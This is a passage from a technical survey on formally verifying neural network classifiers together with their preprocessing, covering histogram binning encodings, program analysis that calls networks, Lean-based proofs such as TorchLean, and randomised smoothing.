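The first constraint puts the reading in exactly one bin, and the second requires its value to lie within that bin's bounds. For example, if x2 = 1, the second constraint becomes 0.25 ≤ r ≤ 0.5. The count h1 is the sum of the eight readings' x1 switches, and the other counts are computed the same way from their own switches. The precondition is that each reading lies within 0.02 of its original value.

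To find the lowest score, the solver can work out which bins each reading can reach:

| Reading | Permitted range | Possible bins | Lowest contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.22 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.24 | 0.22 to 0.26 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 0.38 to 0.42 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 0.53 to 0.57 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.74 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 3 or 4 | 1 |
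| 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 4 | 1 |

The contributions add up to 14, the true minimum, so the label is always A. The encoding gives this result without anyone deriving cumulative constraints or noticing that h1 + h2 stays at 4. When a reading leaves the first bin, another of its switches must be 1, so the encoding keeps the dependence between counts that separate intervals lose.

Ruling out impossible bins first tightens the relaxation that solvers usually start from, in which each switch can take any value from 0 to 1. Without the table's third column, this relaxation lets the reading 0.10 rise to 0.12 and put 24% of its weight in the third bin, because 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12. Spreading all the readings this way lowers the score to 11.92, which is too low to prove anything. With the impossible bins removed, the relaxation gives exactly 14. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette call a formulation "ideal" when every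 corner of its relaxation has whole-number switches, and the encoding has this property once the bins are cut down to the permitted ranges. A real network would still add its own ReLU switches, and the solver would have to branch on those.

### The number of switches

The encoding needs one binary variable for each combination of reading and bin. The running example has 32, and the permitted ranges fix 28 of them. The other four form two linked pairs, so the solver has only two yes-or-no choices to make, and these produce the four reachable histograms.

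Encoding the byte histogram of a one-megabyte file would require 256 million switches. If an attacker can overwrite any two bytes, the solver can't fix any of the switches in advance, because each byte might be one of the two. Using the replacement lemma, the same attack could be encoded with 512 inputs and a few hundred constraints, whatever the size of the file.

The encoding also has many switch settings that produce the same histogram. If 20 readings lie just below one edge, the switches have 2^20, or about a million, possible settings. But the histogram depends only on how many readings cross, so there are 21 possible histograms. Using one integer variable per edge to count the readings below it removes this duplication. The cumulative constraints from the previous section bound these variables, so the smaller encoding relies on that lemma again.

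### Readings exactly on an edge

Like any mixed integer model of a jump, the constraints above let a reading of exactly 0.25 count in either neighbouring bin, but not in both or neither, because each reading must have exactly one bin. The result is still sound because the model includes everything the real code can do. At worst, the solver reports a violation with a reading exactly on an edge, and running the real code on the reported readings shows whether the violation is genuine.

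Replacing r < 0.25 with r ≤ 0.25 − ε, for some small ε, removes the ambiguity, but it is safe only if no reading can fall between 0.25 − ε and 0.25. Otherwise, the model excludes those readings, and the verifier would miss any violation among them. This condition is easy to meet for bytes, which are whole numbers, so "less than 64" means the same as "at most 63".

Another option is an SMT solver, a tool that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic. It accepts strict inequalities, so the user can write the rule as the code applies it: x1 is true exactly when 0 ≤ r < 0.25. With any encoding, the code's own arithmetic may still put a reading on the wrong side of a bin edge.

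### Bins as network layers

Most network verifiers read a graph of layers instead of a list of constraints. Binning fits into such a graph because each indicator is a difference of two steps. For readings between 0 and 1 and an edge a strictly between them, r − a always lies between −1 and 1, so

H(r − a) = floor(r − a) + 1

where floor rounds down to a whole number. The binning therefore becomes three layers. A linear layer subtracts each of the three inner edges from each of the eight readings, which gives 24 values. A second layer applies floor to them, and another linear layer adds the results up into four counts. ONNX has an operator for each of these steps, and floor also puts a reading of exactly 0.25 in the correct bin.

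Even a simple verifier would then get the right answer in the running example. The score, written in terms of the steps, is 24 minus the number of readings at or above 0.25, minus the number at or above 0.50. Only one step in this expression can change, the one that compares the reading 0.24 with the edge at 0.25. Bounding that step by 0 and 1 gives a lowest score of 14, whereas bounding the counts in the same way gave 11. The verifier gains this precision only if it carries expressions back through the linear layers, as bound propagation with lines does, instead of computing a separate range for each count.

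Few verifier descriptions list the necessary operator. In the tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected for VNN-COMP 2025, PyRAT's developers include floor among the functions with "precise abstractions", but claim completeness only for ReLU networks. The examples given for α,β-CROWN are all continuous functions (ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions and pooling), although it can also use mixed integer programming on smaller networks. The description of nnenum covers only ReLU networks. In tools that support ONNX's sign operator, a user might instead build each step with the usual conversion, (1 + sign(r − a))/2. But sign returns 0 at 0, so a reading exactly on an edge would count as half in each adjacent bin.

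Putting the binning in the graph also makes the proof depend on more of ONNX. Roy and colleagues point out that a VNN-LIB query doesn't specify the version of ONNX's operator set, so the verifier has to read it from the model file. They recommend recording both versions with every verification task, which is sometimes not done in current practice.

### Models that already contain steps

Verifiers for binarised networks handle far more steps than the 24 in this example. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette treat binarised, quantised and ReLU activations as one family, which they call staircase functions. Each piece of a staircase function is either flat or has the same slope as every other non-flat piece. A reading's contribution to the score falls from 3 to 2 to 1 as the reading rises, so it is a staircase function with only flat pieces.

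The tightest linear description of a neuron with a staircase activation can require exponentially many inequalities, because the neuron's input is a weighted sum of many values. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette therefore start with a few inequalities and add others only when the current solution violates them. They can find a violated inequality in slightly more than linear time. Binning is easier in this respect because each staircase takes a single reading as its input, but the number of readings makes the problem difficult.

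Tree ensembles are step functions too. Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, such as "h1 ≤ 2.5", and each leaf holds a score. An integer encoding needs one binary variable for each distinct threshold and one for each leaf. A leaf's variable can be 1 only if every comparison on its path leads to that leaf, and each tree must select exactly one leaf. When the features are counts, no input falls exactly on a threshold such as 2.5, so the encoding needs no special handling there.

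A pipeline like EMBER2024's feeds histograms to tree ensembles, so a single integer program could encode both the binning and the trees with binary variables and no ReLUs. The file's length would still determine how many binary variables the binning needs.

### Checking the bounds for a new operator

A developer who wants to add a step operator to a verifier has to supply rules for bounding its output, and a mistake in these rules can make the verifier unsound. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024), in *ConstraintFlow*, introduced a small language for writing such rules and a tool that checks them. In one common scheme, the rules give each neuron four bounds: a lowest number, a highest number, a lower line and an upper line. In ConstraintFlow's notation, rules for H could look like this:

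```
Step -> prev[l] >= 0 ? (1, 1, 1, 1) :
        (prev[u] < 0 ? (0, 0, 0, 0) : (0, 1, 0, 1))
```

`prev[l]` and `prev[u]` are the lowest and highest values of the step's input. The output is 1 if the input can't be negative, 0 if it is always negative, and otherwise lies between 0 and 1.

The tool turns each branch into a query for the SMT solver Z3, which checks whether the output H(s) always satisfies the four new bounds when the input s lies between l and u. The query covers all values of l, u and s, so a proof holds for every network that uses the operator. If the developer had written `prev[u] <= 0` in the second line, Z3 would return the counterexample s = u = 0, where the rules give an output of 0 but the true output is 1. Putting a reading of exactly 0.25 in the wrong bin is the same kind of mistake.

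To test the tool, Singh and colleagues planted random bugs in the rules of existing verifiers, for example by swapping a plus for a minus or a lower bound for an upper one. It detected the bugs for every operation. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) gave the language a formal semantics and tried five new operators, including the absolute value and HardSigmoid, a sigmoid built from straight line segments. Each correct set of rules took less than six seconds to check. All five operators are continuous, so the experiments don't include a step function, but checking H requires only comparisons, which Z3 handles well.

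Functions built on exponentials are harder to check. Singh and colleagues left out sigmoid and tanh because questions about them may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer all of them. The checks cover only the mathematical rules, so the verifier's source code can still implement those rules incorrectly.

Writing good rules still takes specialists, but Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) use a language model for part of this work in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*. The model proposes rules for an operator, and the checker either accepts them or returns a counterexample and a score for how far they are from sound, after which the model tries again. Since the checker has to accept the final rules, their soundness doesn't depend on trusting the language model.

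### Checking every histogram

Binning reduces a continuous range of readings to a finite number of histograms, and when that number is small, the user doesn't need a solver. Eight readings in four bins have only 165 possible histograms. When run on all of them, the classifier labels 87 as A and 78 as B. Once these labels are stored, the user can check a file by listing its reachable histograms and looking up their labels.

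In general, n readings and K bins have (n + K − 1)!/(n!·(K − 1)!) possible histograms, and this number grows quickly:

| Readings | Bins | Possible histograms |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 165 |
| 1,000 | 4 | About 168 million |
| 8 | 256 | About 5 × 10^14 |
| 1,000 | 256 | More than 10^270 |

A full table is therefore practical for short signals and coarse bins, but not for the byte histogram of even a very small file.

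Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, deliberately make the number of cases small. They study networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and replace a lookup table too large to carry on board. Their method adds a layer that rounds each of the five inputs to the nearest value in the table. The original network can then receive only 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 different inputs, so a program can try them all.

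On a single processor core, this took 0.38 seconds for a network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons, and 0.87 seconds for one with seven layers of 100. The user can then check any number of properties against the stored outputs. For one property that is usually slow to verify, Jia and Rinard compared their method with the verifier ReluVal:

| Method | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
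| ReluVal, on several cores | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Enumeration of the 60 relevant inputs, on one core | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |

However, ReluVal's result covers every real-valued input to the original network, while enumeration covers the network with the rounding layer. The aircraft therefore has to run that layer too, which adds about 2% to the running time.

The smaller network recommends the same action as the lookup table for 96.87% of the table's entries, and the larger one for 98.54%. Rounding leaves these entries unchanged, so the figures don't measure any accuracy lost to rounding. For inputs between the entries, Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations in which using the nearest entry gave effective advice.

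The figure of 60 inputs also seems too low, for a reason that applies to binning as well. The property covers angles to the other aircraft from −0.4 to −0.14 radians. Two of the table's angles, −0.314 and −0.157, lie in that range, and a count of 60 is consistent with including only those two. But Jia and Rinard's definition includes every value that a permitted input can round to, and −0.4 rounds to −0.471, which lies outside the range. Including that angle would bring the total to at least 90. The pass over all 860,672 inputs does cover the missing ones.

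Jia and Rinard note that their method works for any deterministic program with few inputs, as long as the application tolerates the rounding. This is useful for preprocessing because it doesn't require a formal model of Python or NumPy. Suppose the pipeline in the running example first rounded every reading to two decimal places. With shifts of up to 0.02, each reading could take five values, giving 5^8 = 390,625 cases, few enough to run through the deployed code one by one. The rounding would alter the classifier slightly, since a reading of 0.246 would become 0.25 and move to the second bin. With 1,000 readings, there would be 5^1000 cases, which is too many to run.

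### Soft binning

Soft histograms suit gradient methods, and building them from ramps would also let ordinary ReLU verifiers handle the whole pipeline. But no continuous function can closely approximate a unit step everywhere.

To see why, let g be any continuous substitute for H. If g(0) is at most 1/2, g is wrong by at least 1/2 at zero, where H is 1. If g(0) is more than 1/2, by continuity g is also more than 1/2 slightly to the left of zero, where H is 0. Either way, g differs from H by at least 1/2 somewhere. Making the curve steeper narrows the region where the error is large but doesn't reduce the largest error.

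Replacing steps with ramps can make a false property provable. Suppose a ramp replaces the step at 0.25, rising from 0 at 0.23 to 1 at 0.27, and a similar ramp replaces the step at 0.50. When the reading 0.24 rises to 0.26, the first ramp reaches only 0.75, so the lowest score in the soft pipeline is 14.25. A verifier could correctly prove that the soft score always stays above 14.1, even though the real score can fall to 14.

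A proof about the substitute therefore needs a further argument that links it to the real steps. One way is to choose a ramp that never lies below the step. For the edge at 0.25, such a ramp could start at 0.23 and reach 1 at 0.25:

(ReLU(r − 0.23) − ReLU(r − 0.25))/0.02

In the example, the score falls as the steps rise, so replacing each step with a ramp that is never below it gives a soft score that never exceeds the real one. With such ramps at both edges, the lowest soft score is 14, so the real score can't be lower. This method occasionally raises a false alarm, when a reading can enter the ramp but can't reach the edge. A narrower ramp causes fewer false alarms.

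In a real network, raising a count might raise or lower the score. The user would then need a second ramp that never lies above the step, and the verifier would have to allow every value between the two ramps. Alternatively, the developer can deploy the soft binning and retrain the network on it. The proof then applies directly to the deployed classifier, as it does with Jia and Rinard's rounding layer.

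### A precedent from speech recognition

The most complete example of this approach is *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which verifies classifiers of spoken words from the waveform onwards. For each short frame of a recording, the preprocessing computes the energy in each of ten frequency bands. An LSTM then processes the frames one at a time, carrying information from each frame to the next.

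The standard description of this preprocessing has many steps, including a Fourier transform. Ryou and colleagues regrouped them into four stages:

1. Multiply the samples by one fixed matrix, which combines the filtering, the windowing and the Fourier transform.
2. Square every entry.
3. Multiply by a second fixed matrix, which adds up the energy in each band.
4. Take the logarithm of every entry.

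The verifier handles the two matrix stages exactly. For the other two, Ryou and colleagues derived upper and lower bounding lines. If x lies between l and u, x² lies below the line (u + l)x − ul, which joins the ends of the curve, and above the parallel line that touches the curve at the midpoint of the range. The lines are (u − l)²/4 apart, so halving the range cuts the gap to a quarter. The lower line sometimes needed adjusting to stay above zero, because the next nonlinear stage takes a logarithm.

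They tested the method on recordings of spoken digits with a network that was 83.6% accurate, using the first 100 recordings it classified correctly. The attacker could change every sample by a fixed amount, measured in decibels relative to the loudest sample. At −90 dB, about 1/32,000 of the loudest sample, the basic version of the verifier certified 86% of the recordings. Replacing the lines for the square and the logarithm with separate intervals reduced this to 61%. At −80 dB, the same replacement reduced it from 70% to 20%. The network and the permitted changes were the same in each comparison, so the whole loss came from how the verifier represented the preprocessing. This is direct evidence that the dependence between features matters in a real pipeline as well as in the running example.

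The permitted changes are very small. On a harder dataset of 35 spoken words, a more precise version of the verifier certified 75% of recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. A 16-bit recording at full volume has steps of about −90 dB, so a change of −100 dB is too small to alter any sample in that format. At −70 dB on the digits, where the changes are about ten such steps, the more precise version certified twice as many recordings as the basic one. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) also includes the squares and logarithms of speech preprocessing in the verified model.

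Speech features suit this method better than histograms do. Every stage is continuous, so the bounding lines get closer to the curve as the range shrinks, unlike those around a step. The preprocessing also performs the same operations on every recording of a given length, so two fixed matrices can replace most of it. The verified model takes an array of samples as input, so it doesn't include the code that reads them from an audio file.

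## Analysing the pipeline as one program

The encodings in the previous section add the preprocessing to the network verifier's model. A fourth approach instead adds the network to the analysis of a program. The guarantee then applies to the whole program, which calls the network as one of its functions.

The argument for this approach is that the surrounding code determines both which inputs the network can receive and how its output is used. *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser et al., 2021) gives the example of a car whose program sends the current direction, speed and sensor image to a network that helps set the acceleration. Suppose we want to verify that the car never exceeds a certain speed. The current speed restricts the network's inputs, and the network's output affects the next speed, so neither the program nor the network can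 be analysed properly without the other.

### A network call inside a program analysis

Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. The analyser restricts itself to simple sets, called an abstract domain, such as one interval per variable. If r lies between 0.22 and 0.26, then after the statement `x = r - 0.25` the analyser computes that x lies between −0.03 and 0.01. At an `if` that could go either way, it follows both branches and joins the results into one set containing both. At a loop, it repeats the body until the sets stop growing. If they keep growing, it enlarges them sharply, for example by dropping an upper bound, so that the analysis ends. These steps can add impossible values but never lose a possible one, so any property that holds for every value in the final sets holds for every run of the program. Bound propagation applies the same idea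 to the layers of a network.

An ordinary program analyser can't follow thousands of weighted sums and ReLUs precisely, so it usually assumes that the network may return anything. This is sound but rarely proves much. Christakis and colleagues instead pass the call to a specialised network analyser, a method they call neuro-aware program analysis. When the program analyser reaches a statement `o = nn(i1, ..., in)`, the analysis proceeds as follows:

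1. The program analyser takes everything it has inferred about the program's variables and keeps only the constraints on i1 to in.
2. A conversion function translates these constraints into the network analyser's format.
3. The network analyser computes a set that contains every output the network can give for those inputs.
4. A second conversion function translates this set back, and the program analyser uses it as the new range of o.

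The program analyser then continues with the next statement. If the call is inside a loop, the analyser repeats the exchange on each pass until the sets stop changing. The conversions may enlarge a set but must not drop any of its members, so the combined analysis is sound if both analysers are.

### Results on Racetrack

Christakis and colleagues tested the method on Racetrack, a benchmark in which a vehicle must reach a goal on a grid without hitting an obstacle. About 400 lines of C track the vehicle's position, velocity and distances to goals and obstacles. A network with 64 ReLUs in each hidden layer takes 14 such values as input and chooses the acceleration. The program repeats this for up to 50 moves.

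The 26 variants differ in the map, the network's training, the kind of noise and the surrounding program. With environment noise, the program may replace the chosen acceleration with zero unless an obstacle is near. With network noise, it may use any acceleration that the network could give a confidence above 0.25. Either kind of noise makes the number of possible journeys grow exponentially with the number of moves, so trying them all is impractical.

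The program analyser was Crab, which works on LLVM bitcode, a low-level form that compilers can produce from C. The researchers combined it with one of two network analysers, DeepSymbol or ERAN, and ran a separate analysis for each start cell. With well-trained networks, the combinations proved that the vehicle always reaches the goal without crashing from this many cells:

| Map | Noise | Cells proved, DeepSymbol | Cells proved, ERAN | Minutes per cell, DeepSymbol | Minutes per cell, ERAN |
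|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barto-small | Environment | 216 | 214 | 15 | 8 |
| Barto-big | Environment | 455 | 459 | 19 | 17 |
| Ring | Environment | 499 | 485 | 12 | 18 |
| Barto-small | Network | 170 | 181 | 16 | 8 |
| Barto-big | Network | 109 | 131 | 13 | 14 |
| Ring | Network | 195 | 203 | 8 | 13 |

The environment noise in the table does not apply within three cells of an obstacle. Under this noise, DeepSymbol's results cover 93% of the 233 possible start cells in barto-small and 83% of the 549 in barto-big. Under network noise, they cover 73% and 20%. These figures may be lower partly because the analyser admits every acceleration whose upper confidence bound exceeds 0.25, so loose bounds add moves the network would never make. The remaining cells aren't necessarily unsafe, since the analysis can also fail because its sets are too large.

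When Crab ran alone, with the network allowed to return any acceleration, it proved nothing from any start cell on any map with environment noise. This was true with either of its two most precise abstract domains, Boxes and Polyhedra. Since the program and property were the same, this is good evidence that the exchange with the network analyser was necessary.

With DeepSymbol, most of the running time went to analysing the program. The network accounted for 16% to 30% of it under environment noise. More complex programs took longer to analyse. In one set of variants, the program simulates future moves by calling the network again and reverses the acceleration if the simulation predicts a crash. With a moderately trained network on barto-small, the average time per cell rose from 28 minutes without this check to 72 with one extra call per move and 107 with three. The extra calls let the analysis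 prove some cells it otherwise could not, but with three extra calls it failed on a few cells it had proved with one.

### Precision lost between the analysers

The conversions are a weak point of this method because they can lose precision. In an example from Christakis and colleagues, a network chooses one of eight moves, numbered 0 to 7, and the network analyser has narrowed the choice to 1 or 7. If the program analyser can store only one interval per variable, the conversion has to return the range from 1 to 7. The program analyser then considers five moves that the network can't choose, any of which might lead to a crash. This made intervals too imprecise for Racetrack, so the researchers used Boxes, which can represent "1 or 7" exactly.

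They had to solve a similar problem with arrays. The program stores its maps in arrays, and a typical analyser summarises many elements with one set, so it may conclude that any cell could hold an obstacle. Their solution treats reading an array like calling a network. A special analyser lists all the possible indices, looks up the elements at those indices and returns them. For example, if an array holds 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13, and the program reads one of its first seven elements, the lookup proves that the value is at most 8. This method works for arrays that don't change after the program has initialised them.

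### A histogram loop before the call

Racetrack avoids two difficulties of histogram pipelines. Its program uses only integers, because Crab and most similar tools have trouble with floating-point numbers, and an interface layer outside the C program scales the features for the network. The program also has no loop that counts readings. In the running example, suppose the eight readings are whole hundredths, so that 0.24 becomes 24 and the bin edges are 25, 50 and 75. The C code could be:

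```c
for (int i = 0; i < 8; i++) {
    int k = r[i] < 25 ? 0 : r[i] < 50 ? 1 : r[i] < 75 ? 2 : 3;
    h[k]++;
}
```

Each reading can move by 2 in either direction. For six of the readings, k has only one possible value, so only one count can increase. For the reading 24, k can be 0 or 1, so an analyser that stores one interval per count must allow for each of the first two counts having increased or stayed the same. The reading 74 has the same effect on the last two. After the loop, the analyser has the box of sixteen histograms, whose lowest score is 11, and it can't prove the label.

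The array method doesn't fix this because the loop keeps changing `h`. It would suit a fixed table that gives the bin for each byte value, since the program only reads from it.

Boxes could give the exact answer if the analyser treated each possible value of k as a separate case. It would produce the four reachable histograms, and the network analyser could check them one at a time. The wrappers that Christakis and colleagues wrote already pass collections of sets between the tools. But the number of cases can double at every bin edge. A byte histogram with one reading just below each of its 255 inner edges would produce 2^255 cases.

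Polyhedra keeps linear relations between variables, which suits histograms better. Each pass through the loop raises one count by 1 and i by 1, so the analyser could infer that h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 = i. This holds for any number of readings, even if the analyser loses the upper limits on the separate counts. In the running example, it could also infer that h1 + h2 = 4 and h3 + h4 = 4, equations that a person had to derive to prove a bound on the preprocessing by hand. However, the computation Polyhedra needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so a histogram with 256 bins is probably too large to analyse.

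The conversion must also preserve these equations. If the network analyser accepts only a separate interval for each input, the conversion discards the equations and recreates the box of sixteen. One remedy is to pass only h1 and h3 to the network analyser and add a linear layer that computes h2 = 4 − h1 and h4 = 4 − h3. The score then equals h1 + 12. Since h1 is at least 2, the score is at least 14, and the label is A.

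| Sets passed to the network analyser | Lowest score | Above 13.5? |
|---|---|---|
| One interval per count | 11 | No |
| Four separate histograms | 14 | Yes |
| Intervals for h1 and h3, with a linear layer for h2 and h4 | 14 | Yes |

For a classifier, the program usually calls the network once and compares its label with the expected one. Analysing this should take much less time than analysing Racetrack's 50 moves. But the precision of the result depends mainly on the input sets passed to the network, which are hard to describe because the bin counts depend on one another.

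Analysing the pipeline as one program covers failures that a query about counts leaves out. If the permitted changes include the first byte of the file, which stores the number of readings, the analysis follows the loop for every permitted number. Since changing that byte from 8 to 6 changes the label, a sound analyser would not prove that the label stays A. This requires a parser written in a language the analyser can read. Crab's route starts with C and bitcode, so it doesn't apply directly to the Python function `features`.

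### One language for code, network and property

Combining two analysers still leaves the code, the network and the property in separate formats. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a more ambitious alternative, a single dependently typed language for the whole machine learning pipeline and its properties. In such a language, a type can refer to values and state facts about them. In Lean, the type of a binning function could look like this:

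```lean
def features (r : Vector (Fin 101) n) :
    { h : Counts // h.c1 + h.c2 + h.c3 + h.c4 = n }
```

The input is a list of exactly n whole numbers from 0 to 100, so each reading is again in hundredths. The output is a histogram and a proof that its four counts add up to n. A programmer who forgot to count readings of exactly 100 couldn't complete this definition, because the proof would fail. A Lean wrapper around NumPy's function would need a weaker type or have to exclude the values the function silently drops.

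The type guarantees the total, but a bound on how much the histogram can change when the readings change still has to be proved. Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A single language makes every change of representation an explicit conversion, which in one sense removes the embedding gap, but carrying a proof from raw inputs to features still takes work, now in the conversion functions. The language could express the partial solution in Vehicle, the tool that eliminates simple preprocessing from verifier queries, but wouldn't by itself provide a method for binning.

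They expect clearer gains in checking arithmetic and library calls. If the specification assumes real numbers, the type checker would reject a floating-point implementation, since nobody can prove that the two behave identically. The programmer would have to state which properties of floating-point arithmetic the proof needs. Calling an unverified numerical library such as OpenBLAS would break the guarantee, so developers would have to verify it or generate a replacement from the specification.

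Cordeiro and colleagues call this language an ideal and present no implementation. They expect established tools written in Python and C to be hard to displace, and note that checking such complex types efficiently is still hard. In the short term, they favour formal interfaces. Each component would keep its own language but come with a precise contract, and preferably a certificate that its output meets it. A compiler could then combine the components.

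For histogram preprocessing, a contract could require n readings between 0 and 1 and guarantee counts that add up to n. It could also state the cumulative limits on shifted readings. The verifier would use the guarantee as its precondition, and any implementation that met the contract could supply the counts. The researchers judge that formal interfaces would address the embedding gap but not the implementation gap. Both judgements are predictions, because neither proposal has been tried on a complete pipeline.

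### Proofs that travel with the code

The certificates in these interfaces resemble the proofs in *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), where a supplier delivers a program with a proof of its safety. The recipient checks the proof mechanically, and so doesn't have to trust the supplier or the tool that found the proof. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) extends the idea to programs that combine neural networks with ordinary code.

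For the running example, the delivery would contain the binning code, the network, a proof that the permitted readings always produce a histogram in some set S, and a certificate that the network labels every histogram in S as A. A checker could confirm the proof and the certificate and combine them into a final theorem. The recipient would still need to read that theorem to see which changes to the readings it covers.

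The network's certificate is harder to produce automatically because it has to account for every way the ReLUs can behave. Cordeiro and colleagues report that Marabou can produce such certificates for several piecewise-linear activation functions. Its built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so users have to trust both the code and the arithmetic. Researchers have also written a checker in Imandra, a language and prover that supports exact arithmetic and proofs about the checker itself. The exact arithmetic makes this checker slower.

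### What TorchLean proves and trusts

TorchLean, the framework that George and colleagues built in the proof assistant Lean, is a working example of a shared language for networks and proofs. It uses one computation graph to run a network, compute its gradients and bound its outputs. The guarantees for these parts differ:

| Part | Basis of the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the graph | Precise definition in Lean |
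| Gradients | Proof, provided that each operator's own derivative rule is correct |
| Translation from model to graph | Proof for a simple class of forward programs |
| Bounds on outputs | Proofs for some operators |
| Certificates from outside solvers | A Lean program checks them |
| 32-bit arithmetic | Proof that Lean's own model rounds correctly when results are finite |
| Arithmetic on the actual processor | Assumption |
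| Graphics processor code | Tests or assumptions about its agreement with the Lean definition |

George and colleagues use Lean to check bounds from an outside solver, such as α,β-CROWN, against the graph before accepting them, so users don't have to trust the solver. Lean can't inspect graphics processor code, so a theorem about matrix multiplication applies to the deployed code only if that code agrees with Lean's definition for the relevant array shapes, number formats and order of operations.

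TorchLean covers little of the preprocessing in a malware detector. It can load CSV and NumPy files and split the data into batches. These loaders belong to the part of the framework that runs models, whereas the theorems are about graphs of tensor operations. A detector's table would normally contain features that another program has already extracted, and a proof about the graph wouldn't show that this other program counted the bytes correctly.

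A developer could add binning as a new graph operator by following the process George and colleagues describe. The developer first gives the operator a name, a rule for its output shape and a mathematical definition, then adds rules for derivatives and bounds. For a step at a bin edge, the bounding rule needs only the three cases from the previous section, but even a correct derivative rule would not help a gradient-based search.

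Parsing would be harder to add. TorchLean has an eager mode, which runs operations as the program reaches them and allows loops whose length depends on the data. George and colleagues prove that any one completed run has a graph with the same values and gradients. If `features` ran this way on a file with eight readings, the theorem would provide a graph for that run, but not a single graph that covers files of every length. Tracing has the same limitation.

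The experiments show that checking can be quick, although the networks are small. On a linear classifier of handwritten digits, Lean's checker confirmed robustness for 318 of 360 test images at a perturbation of 0.02 per feature, averaging 0.032 milliseconds each. On 30 verification problems for a larger digit network, Lean's best built-in method proved 6, while an outside solver produced bounds sufficient for 13. Lean would still have to check the solver's bounds before the extra results counted as TorchLean guarantees.

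Even the six results depend on more than Lean's proof kernel, the small program that checks every formal proof. A Python script first converts the ONNX and VNN-LIB files into another format, and the Lean program then recomputes the bounds using the processor's floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel can't verify. The results are therefore checks by a Lean program, which is a weaker guarantee than a theorem the kernel has verified.

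Using Lean's precise model of 32-bit arithmetic avoids that problem but is very slow. In an experiment on a neural controller, one stage of training took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with Lean's arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. A developer would probably train in Python and use Lean only for the final check, so the trained network would again have to be transferred from one system to the other.

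### Translating Python preprocessing

Much deployed preprocessing is already written in Python, so using any of these proposals would require someone to translate it into C, Lean or another supported language. The proof would then cover the translation rather than the original code. If the translator wrote `r <= 0.25` where NumPy uses `r < 0.25`, a reading exactly on the edge would go into the wrong bin, and even a correct proof would describe a different classifier from the deployed one.

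One reply is to reverse the translation, so that the developer writes the preprocessing in the formal language, verifies it there, and then generates the product's code from it. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that generating code from a formal specification is much easier than checking whether existing code meets one. The project on verified tensor operators already does this on a small scale by generating C from definitions in Why3. Lean is also a programming language, so a developer could run the same simple binning function that they verified.

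The developer should also extract the training features with the new code. If the network learned from NumPy's histograms and the product uses generated code with slightly different edge rules, the network proof still applies to the new features, but the measured accuracy may not hold. Replacing the binning is a small job, but replacing a mature file parser takes much more work.

Code generators can also introduce errors. TorchLean can generate PyTorch code from its graph, but George and colleagues list this step among the connections to outside tools, which need their own checks or stated assumptions. A verified generator would extend the proof to the generated code, but not to the Python interpreter, the compiler or the processor.

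A language model could also do the translation and write the proof. A sound proof checker rejects any invalid proof, regardless of its source, so an unreliable model can waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted. Gu, Singh and Singh divided the work this way for a verifier's bounding rules, as described in the previous section. TorchLean similarly checks certificates from outside solvers, although these certificates come from numerical algorithms instead of language models.

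Such a model seems suited to proving histogram lemmas because their statements are short. A person could read the definition of the four bins and the claim that moving each reading by at most 0.02 leaves the score at 14 or more. The proof might run to hundreds of lines, but only the checker would have to process them. Neither the bounding-rule experiments nor TorchLean's results measure how often a model can translate a real file parser and prove properties of it.

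The checker also can't verify that the model translated the Python correctly. If the model's Lean version wrongly but consistently put a reading of exactly 0.25 in the first bin, the model could still prove many true theorems about that version. Running both programs on the same files would help find such errors, but random readings almost never fall exactly on an edge. The tests should therefore include readings at, just below and just above every edge, along with NaN, infinities, values outside the range and files whose stored length is wrong.

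## Certifying the whole pipeline by random sampling

The fifth approach, randomised smoothing, runs the deployed pipeline many times on randomly disturbed copies of the raw input and takes the most common label as the answer. It then uses the vote counts to calculate how far the input can move before that answer might change. It uses only the labels the pipeline returns, so the code doesn't have to be translated or analysed, and the preprocessing may contain loops, library calls and jumps.

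### The Gaussian theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard version. Let F be the whole pipeline, so that F(r) = f(e(r)). The smoothed classifier g adds an independent Gaussian error ε, with standard deviation σ, to every reading and returns the label that F is most likely to give:

g(r) = the label y with the largest P(F(r + ε) = y)

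Suppose the most likely label has probability at least pA, and every other label has probability at most pB. Then g gives the same label to every input whose Euclidean distance from r (the square root of the summed squared movements) is less than

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(s) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below s, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With two labels, the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA).

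The proof is based on the worst pipeline consistent with pA. Moving the input by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The winning label loses the most probability if a flat boundary, perpendicular to δ, separates it from the other label. Its probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. With any other pipeline that has the same pA, the winning label keeps at least this probability, which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(pA).

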